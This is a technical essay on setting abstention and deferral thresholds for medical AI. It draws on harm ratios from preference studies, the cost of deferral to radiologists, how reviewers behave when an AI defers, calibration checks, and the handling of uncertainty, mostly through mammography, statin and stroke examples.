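Results for mammography vary widely too. Boone and colleagues cite an earlier study in which women would accept 500 false positives to avoid one missed cancer. Sicsic, Pelletier-Fleury and Moumjid (2018), in *Women's benefits and harms trade-offs in breast cancer screening*, asked 812 French women to choose between screening programmes that differed in seven features, including deaths, false positives and cost. In their statistical model, every 10 additional deaths had a weight of −1.048 and every 10 additional false positives had a weight of −0.022, which implies that women would accept about 48 false positives to avoid one death. When the researchers allowed preferences to vary between women, the median was 27, and 95% of women fell between about 7 and 127.

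These figures are per death avoided, not per cancer found, so using them as harm ratios requires an estimate of the share of missed cancers that lead to a death screening would have prevented. If that share were one in five, an invented figure, and nothing else about the miss mattered, 27 per death would become 5.4 per missed cancer, and the threshold would be 16%.

Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, ran a similar experiment with 1,018 UK adults on screening for an unspecified cancer. A false negative had a weight of −0.022 and a false positive −0.002, a ratio of about 11. This probably understates the harm ratio, because deaths were a separate feature of each option and had a far larger weight. About two-thirds of participants belonged to a group that would probably choose screening even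 if it had only harms. Their choices reflect enthusiasm for screening and are a poor guide to how they would trade one error against the other.

| Source | Who chose, and about what | False positives accepted per case found | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boone and colleagues | Patients, bowel cancer | 4,250 | 0.02% |
| Boone and colleagues | Professionals, bowel cancer | 1,250 | 0.08% |
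| Study cited by Boone and colleagues | Women, breast cancer | 500 | 0.2% |
| Boone and colleagues | Patients, bowel polyps | 22 | 4.3% |
| Dennison and colleagues | UK adults, unspecified cancer | about 11 | about 8% |
| Boone and colleagues | Professionals, bowel polyps | 6 | 14% |

The design of the question seems to affect these numbers at least as much as the harm of each error does. If they mainly reflected harm, people should accept fewer false positives when the follow-up is more invasive, but the largest ratio comes from the experiment where every false positive led to a colonoscopy.

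### Building the ratio from outcomes

An outcome model combines how long each consequence lasts with how much it lowers quality of life, then adds up the quality-adjusted life years. Burnside and colleagues derived their 2% threshold for breast biopsy this way. In an invented example, finding a cancer now instead of at the next screen gains a woman half a quality-adjusted life year, while a needless recall lowers quality of life by a tenth for eight weeks, a loss of 0.015 quality-adjusted life years. The harm ratio is then about 32 and the threshold 3%.

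The threshold can change a lot with the strength and duration of the anxiety, which nobody knows well. If the anxiety were a fifth as strong but lasted three years, H would be 0.06, the ratio would fall to 8 and the threshold would rise to 11%. Research gives some support to both versions. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes two European studies in which women with false positives still had worse psychological outcomes three years later, and an American study in which the extra anxiety had gone within a year.

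Models of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, are similarly sensitive. In *Global variation of risk thresholds for initiating statins for primary prevention*, when the researchers left out observational studies and used only randomised trials, the threshold fell to a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 11–15% for men, depending on age, and 15–18% for women. *Statins for primary prevention of cardiovascular events in people with HIV* gives an average threshold of 13.8%. At that threshold the benefits slightly exceed the harms instead of equalling them, so it doesn't convert exactly into a harm ratio.

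Outcome models tend to leave out whatever is hard to measure, such as a day off work or the loss of trust after a false alarm. They also look more objective than they are, because someone had to decide how bad each outcome is, such as eight weeks of worry.

### Guidelines, and counting the same event twice

A guideline's treatment threshold implies a harm ratio. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) explains that starting statins at a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease means that the benefit of treating one person who would have an event equals the harm of treating nine who would not. NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines, lowered its threshold from 20% to 10% in 2014, which raised the implied ratio from 4 to 9. The change made 4.5 million more people eligible, according to *Impact of lowering the risk threshold for statin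 treatment on statin prescribing* (Pate, Emsley and van Staa, 2020). A committee might make such a change because of new evidence, a cheaper drug or a different view of side effects, and the threshold alone doesn't show which. A ratio taken from a guideline may therefore include costs unrelated to the patient's health.

Suppose statins prevent a quarter of heart attacks. Among 40 people with a 10% risk, four would have a heart attack without treatment, and treating all 40 would prevent one. A doctor who considers treating and not treating equally good at a 10% risk therefore regards one heart attack as being as bad as 40 courses of treatment, rather than nine.

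A related mistake is the double counting described earlier, which treats one event, such as a second blood clot, as both the disease and its harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues show in their 2018 revision of the threshold model that this makes the threshold too high.

In the earlier example, a drug prevents 80% of clots and causes bleeding in 2% of patients, and a bleed is as bad as a clot. An analyst might define the disease as the second clot but then measure its harm using a 30% risk of another clot. The threshold would be 0.02/(0.8 × 0.3), or 8.3%, and the analyst would compare it with the patient's risk of another clot. Because the 30% is already that risk, the analyst would be reducing the drug's benefit twice for the chance that no clot occurs.

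The correct threshold of 2.5% comes from setting the probability of disease to 1, because the patient certainly has the tendency to clot. A patient with a 5% risk should take the drug, but the mistaken calculation would leave that patient untreated. The revised model also allows for the patient's values. If a patient considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot, the threshold doubles to 5%.

### Inferring a threshold from prescriptions

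Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, looked at what doctors did rather than asking anyone about values. They took the records of 4,705 patients who had a cholesterol test at Stanford Medicine between 2009 and 2013 and had no history of atherosclerotic disease or diabetes. They calculated each patient's ten-year risk of atherosclerotic disease with a standard set of equations, and checked whether a doctor had prescribed a statin within 180 days. Doctors had done so for 1,045 patients (22.2%).

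The researchers then fitted a curve for the probability of a prescription at each level of risk. The probability reached 50% at a risk of 23.0%, which they interpret as the point where doctors were indifferent between treating and not treating. This implies a harm ratio of 3.3. They also report that the probability of treatment equalled the overall treatment rate of 22.2% at a risk of 3.6%, but they acknowledge that this second figure has no meaning in decision theory. In 23,291 patients seen after the equations came out in 2013, the two risk figures were similar, at 23.7% and 3.9%.

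The 23.0% is a shaky estimate of what doctors value. Half of the patients who received statins had a risk of 6.1% or less, so doctors were treating many people far below their supposed threshold. This risk score didn't exist yet and the guidelines of the time used cholesterol targets, so doctors were probably deciding on some other basis.

Prescriptions also reflect what patients will accept. In *Patient Preference Distribution for Use of Statin Therapy*, Brodney, Valentine and colleagues (2021) found that in every risk group below 20%, at most 51% of people wanted a statin after reading about its benefits and harms. If a doctor recommended statins at 10% risk but patients often declined, the doctor's threshold would look much higher in the records.

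### Doctors do not simply maximise expected utility

Inferring a harm ratio from behaviour assumes that doctors act as the threshold formula says they should. The 2014 study of regret tested this with 41 physicians, who decided whether to treat six hypothetical patients. Three might have had a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, and three had acute myeloid leukaemia that might relapse. The ratio of benefit to harm ranged from 1 to 10 in the embolism cases and from 0.33 to 2 in the leukaemia cases. In the first case of each disease, the researchers stated the probability above which treatment was justified, so that arithmetic errors couldn't explain a departure from the formula.

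More physicians treated when the ratio was high, as any threshold model predicts. But a model based on "dual processing", the theory that people combine fast intuition with slow analysis, fitted their choices better than expected utility did. That model starts from the expected-utility threshold and adjusts it using each physician's regret ratings, lowering it for those who would regret a missed treatment more than a needless one and raising it in the opposite case. A model based on regret alone fitted only marginally better than expected utility.

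The comparison somewhat favours the dual-processing model, because that model uses each physician's own ratings while the expected-utility model uses only the published benefits and harms. The sample was also small, at 41 physicians, and 25 of them had never treated the leukaemia. Still, physicians who had just read the correct threshold did not reliably follow it.

*Decision threshold models in medical decision making* (Scarffe, Coates and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 95 articles on thresholds that don't rest on expected utility alone. Of the 68 that named a theory, 24 discussed regret, the most common. Another 16 discussed "hybrid" models, which typically keep the original formula but let the decision-maker weight the outcomes. The review excluded pure expected-utility models by design, and its counts show how often researchers discuss each theory, not which one predicts best.

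### Should an AI copy doctors or correct them?

There is a decent case for copying the thresholds doctors already use. Patel and colleagues argue that doctors' combined decisions reflect patient preferences, costs and shortages that would be hard to capture in a formal model. Courts have also long judged doctors by what other doctors would do in similar situations. And if an AI recommends treatment at a much lower risk than local doctors do, they may ignore it.

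But doctors may be working from old evidence or treating some groups worse than others, and an AI that copied them would make those faults permanent, as Patel and colleagues themselves warn. Only 60 of their 4,705 earlier patients were Black, so the inferred threshold shows very little about how doctors treated Black patients. Regret is also a doubtful guide, because it can include fear of being sued. A doctor who fears a lawsuit over a missed cancer but not over a needless recall has a reason to recall a woman even if the recall wouldn't benefit her.

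It seems better to use the calculated threshold to correct doctors' practice, and to use their practice as a check on the calculation. If a hospital calculates a threshold of 5% but its doctors act at 15%, the hospital should find out why before switching the system on. Perhaps patients dislike the treatment for a reason the model left out, in which case the model needs changing. If the reason is habit or fear of blame, the hospital should keep the 5%. Until it knows, it can defer cases between 5% and 15%, where the two thresholds lead to different decisions.

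### Does an error count for more when a machine makes it?

Many people seem to consider an AI's error worse than the same error made by a clinician. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more accepting of a cancer missed by a radiologist than of one missed by an AI. They saw human error as understandable and expected technology to work. Two of them pointed out that an AI's mistakes could be systematic, whereas one radiologist's bad day affects few women.

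Health workers hold similar views. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* that staff in a Copenhagen radiology department would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans but only 6.8% from AI. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64% of respondents wanted AI for disease screening to outperform the average specialist.

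When patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, had to rank options in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease*, however, they cared much more about the error rate and having a second check than about whether a human or an AI made the decision. They valued human and AI checks almost equally. People may object to machine errors in the abstract but care less about the source of an error when avoiding AI means giving up accuracy.

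A missed cancer does a woman the same physical harm whether an AI or a clinician missed it, so B should start out the same for both. Systematic errors are worth testing for, but they affect how many errors occur, not how bad each one is. Loss of trust can cause further harm. If women stop attending screening after an AI error makes the news, some cancers will go undetected, and a hospital could add an estimate of that harm to B.

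Adding a penalty just because the error came from a machine can reduce the AI's errors but increase the overall harm to patients. Suppose a hospital multiplied the harm of every AI error by about 1.7, the ratio of the two Copenhagen error rates, but left the harm of the radiologist's errors unchanged. The abstention zone in the mammogram example would widen from 0.46–26% to about 0.26–37%. Women with a 26% to 37% probability of cancer would now go to a radiologist, who would miss enough of their cancers to do more harm than recalling them all.

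### Settling on a range

A team setting a threshold should first write down exactly what happens after each error, including how soon a missed case would be found. It should then ask the people who would live with the errors how they weigh them. In screening, these are the people the programme invites, not only those who have had cancer. The team should ask clinicians separately. Boone and colleagues note that clinicians understand the tests better, while the public undergoes and pays for them. In their experiment, the median patient's ratio for bowel cancer was more than three times the median professional's, and pooling the two groups hides that disagreement.

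An estimate of harm should use at least two methods whose biases differ. Counting unneeded procedures and building an outcome model make a good pair, because the first relies on a person's overall judgement and the second on separate estimates of each harm. Any survey should give numbers of people as well as percentages, and should repeat some questions with a different prevalence to test whether the ratio changes. The results should include how many people refused to trade, since leaving them out would lower the ratio. Guidelines and past decisions can then serve as a check.

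The result should be a range, because a single figure would hide how much the answers vary and which decisions depend on them. Suppose the plausible harm ratios for the mammogram run from 10 to 100, with the same radiologist and deferral cost as before. At a ratio of 10, the abstention zone is 0.92% to 41%. At 100, it is 0.09% to 6.6%. At any ratio in that range, the system should clear women below 0.09%, defer those between 0.92% and 6.6%, and recall those above 41%. The woman with a 2% chance of cancer goes to the radiologist in every case. The disagreement about values affects only women between 0.09% and 0.92% or between 6.6% and 41%, and in a programme where 1% have cancer, far more of them will probably be in the lower group.

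## Putting a cost on deferral

The deferral cost of 0.05 in the mammogram example is invented, as was the harm ratio. To replace it with a real figure, a hospital has to work out what happens when a case goes to a reviewer. The reviewer spends time on it, the patient waits, the reviewer may order more tests, and the reviewer is sometimes wrong. Only some of these effects belong in c. The reviewer's errors are already counted in Se and Sp, the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, so including them in c as well would make deferral look worse than it is.

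| What deferral costs | Who bears it | Where it enters the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's time | The health service, for every deferred case | c |
| Worry and inconvenience while waiting | Every deferred patient | c |
| Extra tests | Patients for whom the reviewer orders them | c, as an average per deferred case |
| Disease that gets worse during the wait | Patients who have the disease | Reduces Se |
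| The reviewer's errors | Patients whom the reviewer gets wrong | Se and Sp |

### Converting minutes and money into recalls

In the example, H is the harm of one unneeded recall, so c must be measured in unneeded recalls. A radiologist's time costs money, while the harm of a recall is mostly lost wellbeing, so the hospital needs an exchange rate between the two. Health economists use the amount a health service will pay for one quality-adjusted life year. *Quantified health and cost effects of faster endovascular treatment* (van Voorst, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) uses €80,000 for the Netherlands.

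In the previous section's invented outcome model, a needless recall loses 0.015 quality-adjusted life years, which is worth €1,200 at that rate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a radiologist costs €120 an hour and a review takes five minutes. The review then costs €10 and c is 0.008, so the abstention zone runs from 0.22% to 27%. The original c of 0.05 would pay for half an hour of a radiologist's time.

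The recall also costs money, for the extra imaging and the clinic appointment. A hospital that includes the financial cost of the review has to include that of the recall. Doing so raises H, which lowers both c and the harm ratio.

The deferral cost c includes the average burden of any extra tests. If the radiologist orders an ultrasound for one in ten deferred women, and each ultrasound is a tenth as burdensome as a recall, c rises by 0.01. Se and Sp should then describe the radiologist's decision after seeing any ultrasound results, because otherwise the calculation would include the test's burden but not its findings.

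### A day's wait and an hour's wait

Waiting harms patients who have the disease because late treatment does less good. If the wait destroys a fraction f of the benefit B, finding the disease is worth (1 − f) × B. A slow reviewer with sensitivity Se is therefore worth as much as an instant reviewer with sensitivity Se × (1 − f), and this product replaces Se in both threshold formulas. The earlier example of slow review subtracted a loss from delay for every woman with cancer, including those whose cancer the radiologist misses, who lose all of B anyway. Subtracting it only for the cancers the radiologist finds moves the upper threshold in that example from 20% to 21%.

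For screening, a short wait hardly matters. England invites women every three years. If a missed cancer stays untreated until the next screen and the harm builds up evenly, a one-day wait would remove about a thousandth of B without noticeably changing either threshold. A four-week backlog would remove 2.6% of B and lower the upper threshold from 26% to 23%.

Stroke is very different because brain tissue dies while the patient waits. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can remove it through a catheter, a procedure called thrombectomy. van Voorst and colleagues used the records of 2,892 Dutch patients to simulate the five years after treatment. Each hour saved gained 0.22 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), or 1.3 days of healthy life per minute. *Quality of life and cost consequence of delays in endovascular treatment* followed simulated Chinese patients for the rest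 of their lives and found a loss of 0.45 QALYs per hour of delay.

To turn this into f, we need the total benefit of thrombectomy. *Cost-effectiveness of mechanical thrombectomy within 6 hours of acute ischaemic stroke* puts it at 0.794 quality-adjusted life years over 30 years in China, so an hour's delay would lose 57% of it. *Endovascular Thrombectomy for Ischemic Stroke Increases Disability-Free Survival* reports about two years of healthy life saved in patients whose scans showed brain tissue that doctors could still rescue, so an hour's delay would lose about 22%. Dividing one model's result by another's is crude, and the hourly loss varies, from 0.09 to 0.36 in the Dutch simulation, but f is clearly far larger than a thousandth.

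The table shows how such delays would change the abstention zone. It uses the same harms, reviewer and c as the mammogram example so that only the delay changes. A real stroke service would need its own values.

| Wait for the reviewer | If an hour destroys 22% of B | If an hour destroys 57% of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46% to 26% | 0.46% to 26% |
| 10 minutes | 0.48% to 22% | 0.51% to 18% |
| 1 hour | 0.59% to 12% | 1.1% to 6.8% |
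| 2 hours | 0.83% to 8.1% | No zone |

At the faster rate, the deferral zone disappears after about 96 minutes. After that, the system should act or rule out by itself in every case, even though the reviewer is as accurate as before.

A hospital can avoid much of this by calling the stroke team and the reviewer at the same time, and standing the team down if the reviewer sees no clot. Patients with a stroke then lose almost no time, and a false alarm leads to a wasted call-out instead of a needless procedure.

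### How reviewers behave when the AI abstains

The formulas use the reviewer's accuracy on deferred cases, which may change when the reviewer knows that the AI has abstained. The best evidence so far is an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which 259 clinicians treated written cases of acute respiratory failure. It used the records of 45 real patients from one hospital, and at least four physicians had reviewed each record to settle the diagnoses. The AI scored every patient for each of the three possible conditions, making 135 predictions in total.

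Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any prediction the researchers had chosen to hide. Only about a tenth of the 28 hidden predictions were correct. Before starting, this group had to confirm that a deferral was not evidence for or against the condition.

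These are the results on those 28 predictions:

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses correct | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diseases missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diseases wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Treatment decisions correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the advice was withheld, clinicians made different errors, even though the problem appeared solved judged by diagnostic accuracy alone. Their rate of missed diagnoses was 46%, compared with 39% with no AI (a relative increase of 18%), and their rate of missed treatments was 42%, compared with 31% (a relative increase of 35%). Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

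Suppose the radiologist in the mammogram example also misses 18% more cancers when the AI abstains. This relative increase raises misses from 13% to 15.3% and lowers the upper threshold from 26% to 23%. Treating the 18% as percentage points would wrongly put misses at 31% and the upper threshold at 13%. If misses rose by 35%, as missed treatments did, the upper threshold would be 20.5%. The lower threshold stays between 0.47% and 0.49% for both relative increases.

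Wrong diagnoses fell by a quarter, which favours deferral. If the radiologist's false alarms also fell by a quarter, from 3% to 2.25%, the lower threshold would drop to 0.43%. The upper threshold would stay at 23%.

Nobody knows whether these increases would carry over to radiologists reading mammograms. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the change. Clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice missed more treatments when the AI abstained (43% against 30%), while the rate barely changed among those who had used it (37% against 35%). That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also had more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants. If familiarity explains the difference, the problem could fade with use.

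The form of the task may also matter. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a deferral to mean the condition was absent, or that the predictions still on display drew their attention to other diseases. A deferred mammogram has no other predictions beside it. Bondi, Koster and colleagues, in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, had earlier questioned whether people behave the same when an AI defers to them. In their wildlife conservation task, people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions.

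A hospital therefore has to measure Se and Sp on deferred cases, with reviewers who know that the AI abstained. This is difficult because sensitivity can only be measured on patients who have the disease. Distinguishing a miss rate of 13% from one of 15.3% by the usual statistical standards would take about 3,600 cancers in each of two groups. A study would need fewer if the same radiologists read the same images with and without the abstention message, but they might remember some of the images. Most hospitals will probably have to estimate a range for Se and Sp and check how much the thresholds change across it.

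### When reviewers run out of time

So far c has represented the value of the reviewer's time. When reviewers have no time to spare, the main loss from reviewing one patient is that another goes unreviewed. Suppose the AI would defer six women today, but the radiologist can read only three images. The table gives the expected saving from each review, after subtracting the usual 0.05.

| Chance of cancer | Decision without review | Saving from review |
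|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | Clear | 0.025 |
| 1% | Clear | 0.094 |
| 2% | Clear | 0.269 |
| 4% | Clear | 0.617 |
| 8% | Recall | 0.634 |
| 20% | Recall | 0.206 |

The radiologist should read the images of the women at 8%, 4% and 2%. Among the women left out, reviewing the one at 20% would have saved the most, 0.206. The cost of each deferral, c, is therefore 0.05 plus 0.206, or 0.256. With that value, the formulas give an abstention zone of 1.6% to 20%, which contains the same three women and has the woman at 20% exactly on its border. If the hospital regards the radiologist's wages as already spent, it should leave out the 0.05, but reviewing the woman at 20% would then save 0.256, so c stays the same.

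Half of the reviews deliver 82% of the total saving. Choosing the three women with the highest risk would have saved slightly less, because the woman at 20% would have replaced the woman at 2%. *Intervention effects based on potential benefit* (Levis, Ben-Michael and Kennedy, 2024) proves that ranking by expected benefit is best for a service that can reach only some of the people it might help. In the paper, that benefit depends on how much the right choice matters to a person and how likely the person is to get the wrong one without the service.

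A screening programme can set c from a few months of predictions, since it can't recalculate c every morning and images don't all arrive at once. It can raise c until the number of women in the abstention zone matches, on average, the number whose images the radiologists have time to read. It is wise to leave some spare capacity, because women wait longer for their results when more images are deferred than the radiologists can read.

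Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, account for such limits in net benefit, the score for testing thresholds. They call the part a hospital can obtain with its resources "realized net benefit". In one of their examples, a model recommends patients for intensive care but only three beds are free, which reduces the benefit. The hospital can recover some of it by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, although a false positive is then worse.

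Overtime is the equivalent for reviewers. Before any charge for time, a review is worth 0.256 units for the woman at 20% and 0.144 for the woman at 1%. If an overtime review costs 0.15 units in total, it is worth buying only for the woman at 20%.

When radiologist time is scarce, wages can be a very poor guide to c. If a recall is equivalent to €1,200, as before, the fourth place on the radiologist's list would save about €250 after the 0.05 charge, while five minutes of wages cost €10. Such a hospital should probably buy more radiologist time before it adjusts any thresholds. Analysts have priced shortages in real services this way, and *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations* found that a shortage of pathology laboratory staff cut the net monetary benefit of a precision-medicine programme by £808,746.

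Simulation can show the daily effect of limiting how many patients a clinician sees. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation in which a clinician sees the top two eligible patients each day from among those likely to return to an emergency department. It subtracts the clinician's wages from the savings on prevented return visits. The same set-up would work for deferred cases, with cases ranked by how much their review would save.

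### How expensive would review have to be?

A hospital that can't determine c can ask how high c would have to be before deferral was no longer worthwhile. Wu and Rus (2026) do this in *Safe to Stop?* for an AI agent that diagnoses emergency patients with abdominal pain. At each step, the agent proposes a diagnosis and a next test. A separate rule then accepts the diagnosis, allows the test, or defers the patient to a clinician. Wu and Rus built the task from the records of 1,834 patients and gave every test a relative cost, such as 1 for a blood count, 12 for a CT scan and 20 for an MRI. Deferring a patient cost 10.

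The rule deferred 21% of the 367 patients. Its cost was 5.57 per patient, and 16.9% of the diagnoses it accepted were wrong. When the agent itself decided when to stop, it never deferred and ordered more than twice as many tests. Its cost was 8.14 per patient, and 30.8% of its diagnoses were wrong.

Wu and Rus then recalculated the costs with deferral penalties from 5 to 30, keeping every decision the same. The rule cost less than the agent alone until the penalty reached about 22, just under the cost of two CT scans. Without the penalty, the rule cost 3.45 per patient, 4.69 less than the agent alone. Dividing that saving by the 21% of patients deferred gives about 22 per deferred patient.

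This break-even point depends on the study's prices, and cheaper tests would make deferral less attractive. In a full work-up, most of the tests the agent requested had no result in the patient's record, but the study still counted each one at full cost. Wu and Rus describe their results as exploratory because they had seen the evaluation patients' outcomes while developing the method.

The costs also leave out the harm of a wrong diagnosis, which is the main reason to defer. Per hundred patients, the agent alone made about 31 wrong diagnoses and the rule made about 13. If each wrong diagnosis were valued at the cost of a CT scan, and the reviewers made no mistakes, the break-even penalty would rise from 22 to about 32, above the highest value that Wu and Rus tried. Missing a case of appendicitis surely does more harm than that, so the true break-even penalty could be far higher, depending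 on how often the reviewers misdiagnose the patients deferred to them.

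## Checking the probabilities before applying the thresholds

The lower threshold in the mammogram example is 0.46%, so the system clears a woman with a predicted cancer risk of 0.4%. Suppose the model is miscalibrated, and 0.8% of the women with that prediction actually have cancer. They should all go to the radiologist, but the system clears them. For 10,000 such women, the expected losses are:

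| | Clear them all | Send them all to the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's time | 0 | 500 |
| Missed cancers | 1,600 | 208 |
| Needless recalls | 0 | 298 |
| Total | 1,600 | 1,006 |

Clearing these women loses an extra 594 units, as much harm as about 30 missed cancers. Overstating the risk does less harm here. If the model gives 10,000 women a risk of 0.8% when the true risk is 0.4%, the unnecessary reviews lose 103 units.

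Miscalibration changes a decision only when a threshold lies between the predicted risk and the true one. If a model halves everyone's risk, a woman whose true risk is 4% gets a prediction of 2% and still goes to the radiologist. But the system wrongly clears women with predictions between 0.23% and 0.46%, and it sends women with predictions between 13% and 26% to the radiologist when it should recall them at once. In screening, the first group is far larger.

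### Looking near the thresholds

A calibration curve plots the observed frequency of disease against the predicted probability. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows one for a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Among patients with a predicted risk of 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the actual risk was 78% to 100%, which is compatible with good calibration. At a predicted risk of 20%, the interval was about 25% to 45%, so the model probably underestimated the risk. A hospital with a threshold near 20% would need to know about that underestimate, even if the rest of the curve looked good.

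Checking a curve near 0.4% takes a lot of data. By the usual statistical standards, a hospital needs about 2,500 women with predictions close to 0.4% to tell a true risk of 0.4% from one of 0.8%. It would need more than 40,000 to show that a true risk of 0.4% is below the 0.46% threshold. The errors that are hardest to detect do little harm, however. If the true risk were 0.5%, clearing 10,000 women would lose only about 70 units.

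A single score for the whole model can hide miscalibration. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk. If 1% of women have cancer and the model halves everyone's risk, this error is only half a percentage point. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) write in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that in many practical cases nobody can estimate it from data. Their alternative, Cutoff Calibration Error, checks calibration over intervals of predicted probability. A hospital could apply the same idea by adding up the predicted risks of all women whose predictions fall between 0.2% and 0.46% and comparing the total with the number of cancers among them.

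The number of cancers counted depends on how long the hospital waits. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 women and followed them for 39 months. The initial screening found 876 cancers, and another 1,125 were found later. Counting only the first group would miss more than half of the total. But some of the later cancers had probably not yet formed at the first screen, so counting them all may overstate what the AI could have found. The hospital should count cancers the same way here as it did when estimating B.

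### Recalibrating at a new site

When a model is used at a new hospital, the simplest correction is to multiply every patient's odds of disease, p/(1 − p), by the same factor. *Minding non-collapsibility of odds ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (2021) describes a model of pain after surgery that predicted an average risk of 57.7% in a new group of patients, but only 36.1% had the outcome. Dividing the observed odds by the predicted odds gives 0.414, and multiplying each patient's odds by this factor greatly improved calibration.

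If the mammogram model predicts an average risk of 1% at a hospital where 2% of women have cancer, the factor for correcting the odds is 2.02. A prediction of 0.4% becomes 0.8%, so the woman goes to the radiologist. A prediction of 20% becomes 34%, so the system recalls her.

This factor is approximate, because correcting each prediction doesn't have quite the same effect as correcting the average. Suppose the model predicts 20% for half the patients and 80% for the other half, and the true average is 30%. The formula gives a factor of 0.43, which lowers the average prediction to 36%. Software can find the factor that gives exactly 30%.

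Using one factor for every patient also assumes that the model is wrong in the same way for all of them. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for clinicians, recommends a single factor when the disease is more or less common than in the training data. If the calibration curve bends the same way in every sample, the guide recommends fitting a second, simpler model to straighten it. If the curve is erratic, the guide advises against recalibrating, and the hospital would then have no probabilities to compare with its thresholds.

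A single correction may not suit even one screening programme. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI, which scores images from 0 to 100, on mammograms from three types of machine. The cut-off that maximised sensitivity plus specificity was 16 on one machine, 30 on another and 37 on the third. This criterion ignores the harm ratio, so these are not the right thresholds for screening, but they suggest that the same score means different risks on different machines.

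Corrections also go out of date. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British programme where the vendor's threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women. Local calibration cut the recall rate to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines.

Outcomes arrive too slowly to catch such a jump, so a hospital may have to watch the recall rate instead. Kelly and colleagues did this when they ran the AI in the background at two London screening services, with thresholds based on data from about 2016. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. They raised the thresholds after about two weeks. Watching the recall rate is a sensible emergency measure, but it can't replace a calibration check, because the rate can also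 rise when more women have cancer.

### A threshold for a model with a margin of error

Some error remains after recalibration. Rothblum and Yona work out the best threshold when a hospital knows only that every prediction is within some margin, α, of the true frequency. Like Dominitz and Manski, they choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret.

Suppose a group of patients all have the prediction v, their true risk is within α of v, and the usual treatment threshold is t. If the hospital does not treat them, its regret is greatest when their true risk is v + α, and is proportional to v + α − t. If it treats them, its regret is greatest when their true risk is v − α, and is proportional to t − (v − α). These worst-case regrets are equal when v = t, so the threshold remains t.

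But a risk can't be below zero. When v is smaller than α, the worst case for acting is a risk of 0, with a regret proportional to t. The two regrets are then equal when v = 2t − α, which is below t. With a threshold of 5%, a margin of up to 5 percentage points leaves the threshold unchanged, and a margin of 6 points lowers it to 4%. A margin of 10 points lowers it to zero, so the hospital acts on everyone. Large margins raise thresholds near 100% in the same way.

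If the hospital knows only the average error, the threshold falls faster, because the error could be concentrated in a few patients. A 5% threshold falls to 0% once the average error exceeds about 5.3 percentage points.

The choice between clearing and reviewing a mammogram has the same form, with t = 0.46%. A margin of one percentage point, which would be excellent for most purposes, lowers this threshold to zero and sends every woman the system would have cleared to the radiologist. A proportional margin is more useful in screening. If the true risk is between half and twice the prediction, the same reasoning lowers the threshold to 0.37%, and the woman with a predicted risk of 0.4% goes to the radiologist.

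Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries. When the model was well calibrated, shifting the threshold by its largest calibration error often made decisions worse. The largest errors were among the few high-risk patients, but they shifted the threshold for low-risk patients too. Shifting by the average error helped slightly. The benefit was clearer for patients who had been short of oxygen, for whom the model was poorly calibrated. At some thresholds, using the model for these patients was worse than having no model. Shifting the threshold to allow for an average error of 20 points effectively removed this harm.

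### Should uncertainty about a risk change the decision?

Hospitals can often go beyond a margin of error and estimate how likely each possible value of a patient's risk is. Researchers disagree about how much the remaining uncertainty should matter. The statistician Andrew Vickers and colleagues argue that when a choice can't wait, the doctor should pick the option with the highest expected utility, however uncertain the estimate. Riley and colleagues argue that models should report the uncertainty of each person's risk because it can change decisions, although they don't think doctors should always discuss it with patients.

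For a forced choice between clearing and recalling, the arithmetic supports Vickers and colleagues. Each option's expected loss is a straight line in p, so when p is uncertain, the loss depends only on the average of p's possible values, not on how spread out they are.

In an example from Riley and colleagues, allowing for uncertainty in a model's equation changes a decision because it changes the average risk. A man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer was at least 5%. The equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, which favours a biopsy. Allowing for uncertainty in the equation gives a range of possible risks with an average of 4.7%, which favours no biopsy. He should still choose the option with the highest expected utility.

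They also argue that uncertainty can be a reason to seek more information, for instance when 60% of the possible risks are below the threshold and 40% above it. The two sides agree on this, and Riley and colleagues quote Vickers's group as writing that "decision analysis tells us which decision to make for now". But a 60/40 split doesn't show how much more information would help. If every possible risk is between 4.9% and 5.1%, finding out which is right would hardly benefit anyone.

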